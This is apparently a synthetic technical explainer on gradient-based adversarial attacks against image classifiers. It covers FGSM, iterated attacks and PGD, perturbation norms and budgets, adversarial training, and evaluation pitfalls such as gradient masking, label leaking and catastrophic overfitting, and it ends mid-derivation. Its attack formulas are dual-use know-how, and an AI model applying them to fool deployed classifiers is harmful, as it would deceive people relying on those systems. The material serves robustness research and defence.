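# Fast gradient sign and iterated gradient attacks on models trained for a different perturbation type or budget

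## The attacks, the perturbation budget and adversarial training

Fast gradient sign attacks and iterated gradient attacks are methods for making an image classifier give a wrong answer. Both start from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. For each pixel value, the gradient gives how fast the loss would grow if that value increased slightly. The attack then changes the pixels slightly in the directions that raise the loss. The picture often looks unchanged to a person.

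The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels. This helps a good deal, but developers must choose in advance how large the changes may be, how to measure them and which algorithm will search for them, and an attacker can ignore those choices. Simple gradient attacks that mostly fail under the training conditions often succeed under different ones.

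Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called pictures altered to make a network mislabel them "adversarial examples". In the usual formulation, an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is another valid input x′ within a stated distance of x that the model labels wrongly. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. Without the distance limit, an attacker could swap in a picture of something else, and the new label would not be a mistake.

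### Measuring a change

Most work measures δ with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of δ, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For example, the changes (8, −8, 8) and (24, 0, 0) to a three-pixel image both have an ℓ1 norm of 24, but their ℓ2 norms are about 13.9 and 24, and their ℓ∞ norms are 8 and 24. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 therefore allows the first change, which is faint and spread over the whole image, but not the second, which is a single bright dot.

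The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Papers quote it on two scales, which often causes confusion. Computers store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many programs first divide them by 255. An ε of 8 on the first scale is therefore 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. (Some papers write 8/256, but the difference is too small to matter.) For MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the usual ε is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which amounts to 76 of the 255 grey levels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget.

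Budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), lists small rotations and shifts among the perturbation types that no norm limit captures well. A slight rotation hardly alters what a person sees, but it can greatly change the pixel values along every edge.

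### One step, then many

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, by searching for the smallest ℓ2 change that would yield a chosen wrong label. The search was too slow to run inside a training loop. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step computed from one gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) repeated that step many times at a smaller size and called the result the basic iterative method (BIM). *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, May 2017) added a small random step before FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, June 2017) ran the iterated attack from random starting points and called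 it projected gradient descent (PGD), a name borrowed from optimisation.

FGSM computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the true label. The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down. Any value that leaves the valid range goes back to its edge.

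Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker needs only the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes, to maximise the approximate rise in the loss. If g is the gradient and δ is a small perturbation, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term per pixel value. The ℓ∞ limit lets each δᵢ vary independently from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each term separately by choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total rise is about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the error of this approximation is of order ε².

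Under the other norms the pixels have to share the budget, so the best step changes. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the closed forms. With an ℓ2 limit, the best δ is the gradient scaled to length ε. With an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change on the one pixel value with the largest gradient entry. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) states the general rule as a lemma. The loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack. The same gradient can therefore produce faint noise over the whole picture or a single conspicuous dot, depending only on the norm.

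All of this treats the loss as a straight slope. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression that is enough to make FGSM the worst possible ℓ∞ attack, but in a deep network the slope changes along the way. BIM deals with this by looking at the gradient again after every small step:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big) \Big\}$$

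Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to change by the full ε.

PGD uses the same update for ℓ∞ attacks but usually begins at a random point inside the box:

$$x^{(0)} = x + u, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big( x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big) \Big)$$

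with u drawn at random from S, the set of permitted perturbations. The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ box this is the same clipping as before, and for an ℓ2 limit it means shrinking δ to length ε. In training, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST at ε = 0.3. The random start also lets an evaluator run the attack several times on one image and keep the worst outcome.

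A three-pixel example shows the difference. Let x = (100, 150, 3) and ε = 8, and suppose that near x a perturbation δ raises the loss by 2δ₁ + 3δ₂ − ½δ₂² − δ₃. The gradient is (2, 3 − δ₂, −1). The iterated attack uses step size α = 5.

| Point | Pixel values | Gradient there | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (100, 150, 3) | (2, 3, −1) | 0 |
| After FGSM | (108, 158, 0) | (2, −5, −1) | 11 |
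| After iterated step 1 | (105, 155, 0) | (2, −2, −1) | 15.5 |
| After iterated step 2 | (108, 150, 0) | (2, 3, −1) | 19 |

FGSM adds 8 to the first two pixels and subtracts 8 from the third, which would take the third to −5, so it is clipped to 0. The loss rises by only 11, rather than the 43 it would rise if it were linear, because the second pixel overshoots its best value for the attack, 153. The iterated attack also overshoots on its first step, but the second entry of the gradient then becomes negative, so the next step brings that pixel back to 150. The same step would take the first pixel to 110, but clipping holds it at 108. If this model gives a wrong answer once the loss has risen by 18, it withstands FGSM but fails against two iterated steps with the same budget.

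The iterated attack is also imperfect, because with more steps of size 5 the second pixel would alternate between 150 and 155 and never reach 153. A random start that put the pixel at 148 would let it reach 153 in one step.

### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

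The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss on each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the program runs PGD on the images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked images.

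The practice of generating new attacks throughout training goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who weighted the clean loss and the FGSM loss equally. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights using gradients computed at the attacked images, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima, and training a deep network meets neither condition. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

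The set S defines the perturbations the model should resist. If the loss is low for every δ in S, no attack confined to S can succeed, whatever algorithm it uses, and this guarantee is the appeal of the formulation. The objective has no term for perturbations outside S, so two models could both reach a perfect value and still behave quite differently one grey level beyond the edge of S. Mądry and colleagues meant S to represent perceptual similarity, took the ℓ∞ box as a natural first choice, and left more comprehensive sets to future research.

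Adversarial training in practice also falls short of the formula, because it only approximates the inner maximum. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but another one in the box may have a higher loss.

### How the test can differ from the training

The simplest mismatch is a different budget. The ℓ∞ box for ε = 8 contains the box for ε = 4 and sits inside the box for ε = 16, so a model that had solved the min-max problem at 8 would be safe at 4 and would have no protection in the outer part of the larger box. Trained models do not always follow this pattern. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained networks on one-step attacks with a fixed ε and found them robust only at that value. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training image.

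When the perturbation type differs, the permitted sets overlap without either containing the other. For example, a CIFAR-10 model might be trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 attacker can spend the whole budget on one pixel value and move it by 127 grey levels, about sixteen times the training limit. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly, each value moves by little more than 2 levels, well within that limit. How much ℓ∞ training helps against ℓ2 attacks therefore has to be measured by experiment, not inferred from the norms alone.

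The third mismatch is in the attack algorithm, with the perturbation type and budget unchanged. If a model fails here, the adversarial examples were already inside the allowed set S, but the search used in training missed them or the model learned to defeat that search. A better search can fix this in principle, whereas a mismatch in type or budget requires a different S.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This supports the conjecture, but all the evidence comes from the same kind of search, and a search that consistently got stuck would also produce clustered losses.

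### Robust accuracy and stronger tests

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal version as the share for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. In practice, an evaluator measures the share for which a particular attack found no such perturbation. This figure can be too high but not too low, because a weak attack can miss vulnerable inputs, which are then counted as robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that the result depends heavily on how the evaluator configures the attack.

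In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can often use a transfer attack, which involves building adversarial examples on another model and submitting them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that many of their adversarial examples also fooled other networks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used this to attack MetaMind, a commercial service. They sent it images, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, and built adversarial examples against the substitute. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84% of them.

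White-box attacks should beat transfer attacks, because they use strictly more information. When they do not, researchers usually suspect gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this. The predicted labels stay the same because the ranking of the classes does not change, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the standard loss rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had vanished in this way, dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

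Gradient masking was common in early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper's warning signs of masking are still useful: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not, or the success rate fails to rise as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed 100% of the time. Mądry and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough when pixel values run from 0 to 1, because the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

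Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls, which deals with the bouncing in the three-pixel example. One of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*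 (2026) notes that it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models.

AutoAttack guards against a weak attack algorithm, but the evaluator still picks one norm and one ε. Scionis and colleagues object to this and plot robust accuracy against ε instead, because the curves of two models can cross. When they changed ε from RobustBench's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models they ranked under ℓ∞ moved by at least two places.

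## A linear classifier, where the damage can be calculated

The simplest model Goodfellow and colleagues attacked is a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary MNIST images, and 99% of them after FGSM changed every pixel by 0.25, about 64 of the 255 grey levels. People can still read the attacked digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and a change of a quarter of the range is too small to turn one into the other. Deep networks fail in much the same way, but for a linear model one can calculate exactly how much damage an attack does, and therefore how much training at one budget helps against attacks at another.

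### The margin

The model multiplies each of the 784 pixel values in an image x by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b to get the score w·x + b. A positive score means one digit, labelled y = +1, and a negative score means the other, labelled y = −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is therefore positive exactly when the classification is correct. The training loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function, which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

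The gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is −yw times a positive number, so FGSM produces x′ = x − εy·sign(w). The new margin is

$$y(w\cdot x' + b) = y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\, w\cdot\operatorname{sign}(w) = y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

because y² = 1 and each weight times its own sign is its absolute value. No other change in the ε box lowers the margin further. (Clipping pixels to the valid range would reduce the damage, but FGSM would still be the worst attack.) The gradient also has the same signs everywhere, so an iterated attack with enough steps ends in the same corner of the box as FGSM. A linear model therefore has no mismatch between attack algorithms, only mismatches of budget and type.

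An attack of size ε defeats a correctly classified image when ε is larger than the image's margin divided by ‖w‖₁. This ratio is the image's breaking point, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose breaking point is above ε. The model of Goodfellow and colleagues classified 98.4% of the digits correctly, but only 1% had a breaking point above 0.25.

### Training at one budget

Adversarial training puts the attacked margin into the loss:

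$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues printed this with the y in the wrong place, as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). The two versions agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the printed one gives a lower loss for larger weights, as if the attack made those images easier to classify. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) pointed out the error and gave the corrected form.

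Suppose the training budget is 0.25 and ‖w‖₁ is 40, so the attack lowers every margin by 10. The table gives the loss for images with different margins, and how much the loss would fall for each extra unit of margin.

| Breaking point | Margin | Loss under attack | Fall in loss per unit of margin | Right at ε = 0.25? | Right at ε = 0.35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 4.02 | 0.98 | No | No |
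| 0.25 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Borderline | No |
| 0.30 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| 0.40 | 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Yes | Yes |

The image in the first row contributes a gradient to the weights about 400 times as large as the one in the last row. Once an image's distance from the decision boundary is safely above 0.25, increasing it from 0.30 to 0.40 lowers the loss only slightly, although that increase determines whether a test attack with a budget of 0.35 can change the classification.

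If every image has a breaking point of 0.30 under one classifier and 0.40 under another, both classifiers have perfect robust accuracy at the training budget. At a budget of 0.35, the first gets every image wrong and the second gets every image right. Their training losses differ, 0.13 against 0.0025, but multiplying the first classifier's weights and constant by ten would cut its loss to about two billionths without changing any label or breaking point. A low training loss is therefore no evidence of accuracy at larger budgets, which depends on how many images have breaking points above the budget.

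Goodfellow and colleagues saw the fading incentive as an advantage over the older technique of ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss itself and so keeps shrinking the weights however wide the margins are. They also warned that the incentive might not fade in a model too simple to reach wide margins. Galloway and colleagues found this when they retrained the model for 3s and 7s with FGSM at 0.25. For most of the training, the images stayed in the nearly straight part of the softplus, and the penalty never switched off. The finished model classified about 96% of clean images and 71% of attacked images correctly. At a training budget of 0.5, training failed. The two accounts are compatible because the incentive fades separately for each image. An image that is still misclassified at the training budget keeps the incentive to shrink the weights at half its full strength or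 more, regardless of the other images.

The incentive never quite reaches zero, so very long training could in principle keep improving the margins. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses the case where some linear classifier can withstand the training attack on every training point. Gradient descent then turns the weights towards the direction that maximises the smallest attacked margin, for weights of a fixed ℓ2 norm. That direction depends on the training budget, and the weights approach it extremely slowly. The remaining gap after t steps shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

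### Many small changes

Let n be the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. Then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the attack lowers the margin by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but there are more pixels to change.

Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images, with n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and m = 0.05. Each pixel value contributes only 0.0016 to the damage on average, but together they contribute 4.8. An image with a margin of 4, whose correct label has a probability of 98%, ends up with a margin of −0.8 and a probability of 31%. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute value, moving each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random typically changes the score by about 0.09, which is 55 times less than the attack does (55 is the square root of 3,072). This is also why noise makes poor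 training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deeper network on two kinds of random noise, and FGSM still fooled it on 86% and 90% of MNIST images, compared with 89% when it was trained without noise.

There are two corrections to the formula. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that if m stays fixed as n grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the attack gains nothing relative to that score. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, at each size. Fooling 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread over the pixels.

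*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* accounts for the typical weight size m shrinking as the number of inputs n grows. Developers normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n to keep scores on the same scale, so the damage grows as √n. Going from MNIST's 784 inputs to CIFAR-10's 3,072 therefore roughly doubles the damage, whereas it would roughly quadruple if m stayed fixed.

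These corrections are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different weights. When the weights have random signs, the contributions to the clean score mostly cancel, while the attacker's contributions all add up. On the enlarged digits, the weights follow the pen strokes, so the score and the damage grow together. In the experiments in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability*, the vulnerability of trained networks still grew with image size, though strong regularisation weakened this growth and eventually removed it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found that, across a range of network designs, adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose. They left open whether the images or the networks are responsible.

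High dimension and linearity do not by themselves make a classifier vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations. Tanay and Griffin built a problem with 10,000 pixels in which the left half of every image is noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, a change that is easy to see. On the 3s and 7s, Galloway and colleagues reduced the FGSM error from 99% to 59% by starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and training with ℓ2 weight decay, which penalises large weights. But this also raised clean error from 1.6% to 4%.

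### The same weights under another perturbation type

By the dual-norm rule, an ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and an ℓ1 attack lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight. The loss of margin can therefore depend heavily on how the weights are spread. The table below gives this loss for two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images whose weights have the same ℓ2 norm.

| Weights | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1 attack, ε = 1 |
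|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 at ±0.05 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| Ten at ±0.88, the rest at 0 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.88 |

The pattern follows from the shapes of the permitted sets. The corners of the ℓ∞ box are 1.74 from its center in ℓ2 distance, outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, but the ball allows a larger change to any single pixel value. Which attack does more damage therefore depends on the model. If k weights have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, the ℓ∞ attack does more damage than the ℓ2 attack only when k is above about 254.

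Guarantees carry over poorly between norms for the same reason. A model that withstands every change in the ℓ∞ box is certain to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or 0.031, because a larger one could fall outside the box. Similarly, an ℓ2 guarantee at 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255.

The best weights also depend on the norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) restates an older result that the most robust linear classifier for a given norm is the one with the smallest dual norm, among those that give every training point a margin of at least 1. For example, a data set from Feng and Paudice has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and the classifier has no constant b. Ordinary training tends towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/4 tends towards (1, 0), because the attacker can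 reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero. The adversarially trained classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes up to 0.5, and the ordinary one only up to 0.42. Under ℓ2 changes the ordinary classifier is more robust, with a limit of 0.56 compared with 0.5.

Galloway and colleagues showed this failure on real digits. Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalizes ‖w‖₁, which a model can keep low by relying on a few large weights. When they set the pixels with the most positive and most negative weights to full ink, about 20 pixels were enough to reduce the FGSM-trained model to chance accuracy. The undefended model resisted this attack but not FGSM, and the model with ℓ2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both. Poor training is not always the cause, since researchers have proved that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness conflict outright on some data.

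### Whether deep networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that deep networks fail for the same reason as the logistic regression. To make networks easier to train, designers build them from nearly linear parts, such as ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. A linear attack that takes little compute should then work on these networks too, and it did. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted one network's class scores for a single digit as ε varied along the FGSM direction, and the curves consisted of visibly straight segments.

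Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and their algorithm finds every point where a given line crosses from one region into the next. They found many regions between a test image and its FGSM copy. FGSM directions tended to cross more regions than random directions did, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one comparison on normally trained networks. Because the slopes could still be similar across regions, they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the assumption is false. In networks with robust training, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions, although training on one-step attacks can also make a network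 much less linear.

This rules out the strong version of the explanation, in which the image and its attacked copy lie on the same flat piece. But FGSM only requires the loss to rise overall along one line, and the gradient can change a great deal without affecting this. For example, a gradient that goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3) has changed by 300%, but a step along the first axis still raises the loss at exactly the predicted rate.

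*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proved that this weaker kind of linearity is enough for a single gradient step to change the sign of the output in fully connected networks with random weights. As the number of inputs grows, the probability of a sign change approaches 1, while the step becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's length. The result holds for networks of any width, but it covers only ℓ2 steps and untrained networks, so the evidence for trained classifiers is experimental. In the experiments in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability*, the gradient alone closely predicted the measured damage. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing ReLUs from a network's later layers, which makes it more linear, produced attacks that fooled other networks more often.

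The linear account still explains why one gradient is often enough to fool a network, but there are serious competing explanations for why networks are vulnerable at all. Tanay and Griffin attribute the vulnerability to decision boundaries that tilt, along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until they lie close to the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute it to the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, and they note that the field has no consensus. The linear account also does not easily explain the success of iterated attacks, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, because their extra damage comes from curvature that a linear model leaves out.

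## Networks trained on one-step attacks and tested on iterated ones

For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, FGSM and an iterated attack end in the same corner of the box of allowed perturbations, so training against one protects equally well against the other. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, because their gradients change inside the box. A network trained on one-step attacks can classify nearly all one-step adversarial examples correctly but almost no iterated ones, even when both attacks use the same norm and budget.

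### One-step training on ImageNet

Early work on adversarial training used small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues scaled it up to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, for about 150,000 steps on 50 machines, each processing batches of 32 images. After the first 10,000 steps, they replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions, which had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for clean images. The attack budget varied by image, up to 16 grey levels.

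The training attack was a close relative of FGSM. Where FGSM pushes an image away from its true label, the one-step least-likely-class attack pushes it towards y_LL, the class that the model considers least probable:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The iterated version repeats this in steps of one grey level, taking 20 steps at ε = 16. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained network and an ordinarily trained one on the 50,000 validation images.

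| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step least-likely-class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| BIM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
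| BIM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, from 78.4% to 77.6%, and at ε = 16 it raised accuracy on the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. It raised accuracy on the iterated version of the same attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one against BIM at every budget.

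The BIM figures at ε = 16 are much higher than those for the iterated least-likely-class attack because BIM misses many adversarial examples, not because the network is robust. Both attacks search the same box, so the trained network's true robust accuracy at ε = 16 is at most 1.5%.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested larger networks, with twice as many filters in each layer. Accuracy on one-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but accuracy on iterated attacks stayed well below it. They tried training on iterated attacks too, but saw no benefit, and suggested that success might require much larger models. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training on PGD, an iterated attack. Their smallest networks, trained the same way, ended up assigning every image to one class, which fits the suggestion that this training requires larger models.

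The weakness matters most when the attacker has the model's weights. Kurakin and colleagues built attacks on one undefended Inception v3 network and tried them on a second, which differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled the first network also fooled the second, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for the iterated least-likely-class attack. They regarded this as indirect protection, since iterated attacks, which one-step training fails to stop, are also less likely to work on a model the attacker cannot inspect.

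### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack made images easier to classify. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8.

They attributed this to the perturbation revealing the true label, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. In the simplest case, the linear classifier, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the reverse of that pattern to every 7, so a program could identify the digit from the pattern alone. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but a single step is still a simple and predictable change, and the network can learn to infer the label from it.

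The test for leaking compares two attacked versions of the same image, one made with the true label and one without. If the network classifies the first correctly and the second wrongly, the label has leaked. Kurakin and colleagues applied this test to Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack still caused many more errors than the leak prevented. On ImageNet, the leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterated, presumably because several steps give a more varied result.

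They therefore advised evaluators against FGSM and any other one-step attack that uses the true label. Replacing the true label with the model's own prediction, or using the least-likely-class attack, removes the inflated scores, but a one-step test is still not sufficient. The network in the table above was never given an attack made with the true label, and its accuracy on one-step attacks stayed below its clean accuracy. The iterated attack still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

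FGSM with predicted labels also worked badly as a training method. A network trained on it reached only 40.0% accuracy on ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training and 72.2% for one trained on the least-likely-class attack.

Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern in a more extreme form on CIFAR-10. They trained a wide network on FGSM at ε = 8, and it scored 95.1% on FGSM and 0.0% on PGD. The same kind of network trained on PGD scored 56.1% on FGSM and 45.8% on 20-step PGD. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have rated the FGSM-trained network 39 points higher. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to label leaking and to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. They added that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

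### How robustness collapses during training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, a network becomes more robust at first, but then its accuracy on iterated attacks suddenly drops to zero, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training images).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse, which came around epoch 23, in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. To check whether the loss was still nearly linear inside the box, they computed its gradient at each test image and at a random point nearby, then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They called its average over images the gradient alignment.

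| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, whose average loss was never more than 5% higher.

FGSM training computes the loss at one point per image, the corner of the box given by the signs of the gradient, and changes the weights to lower the loss there. The training loss can be low either because the loss has become flatter throughout the box, which is what the developers want, or because it still rises near the image and then falls before the corner.

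A second-order approximation shows how much bending this takes. Let g be the gradient at the image, p = sign(g) the direction of the FGSM step, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step of size α changes the loss by about

$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{T}Hp$$

The first term is the increase in loss from the linear case, and the second is the effect of curvature. If the loss curves downwards along p, pᵀHp is negative, and the increase peaks at α* = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp) and falls back to zero at 2α*.

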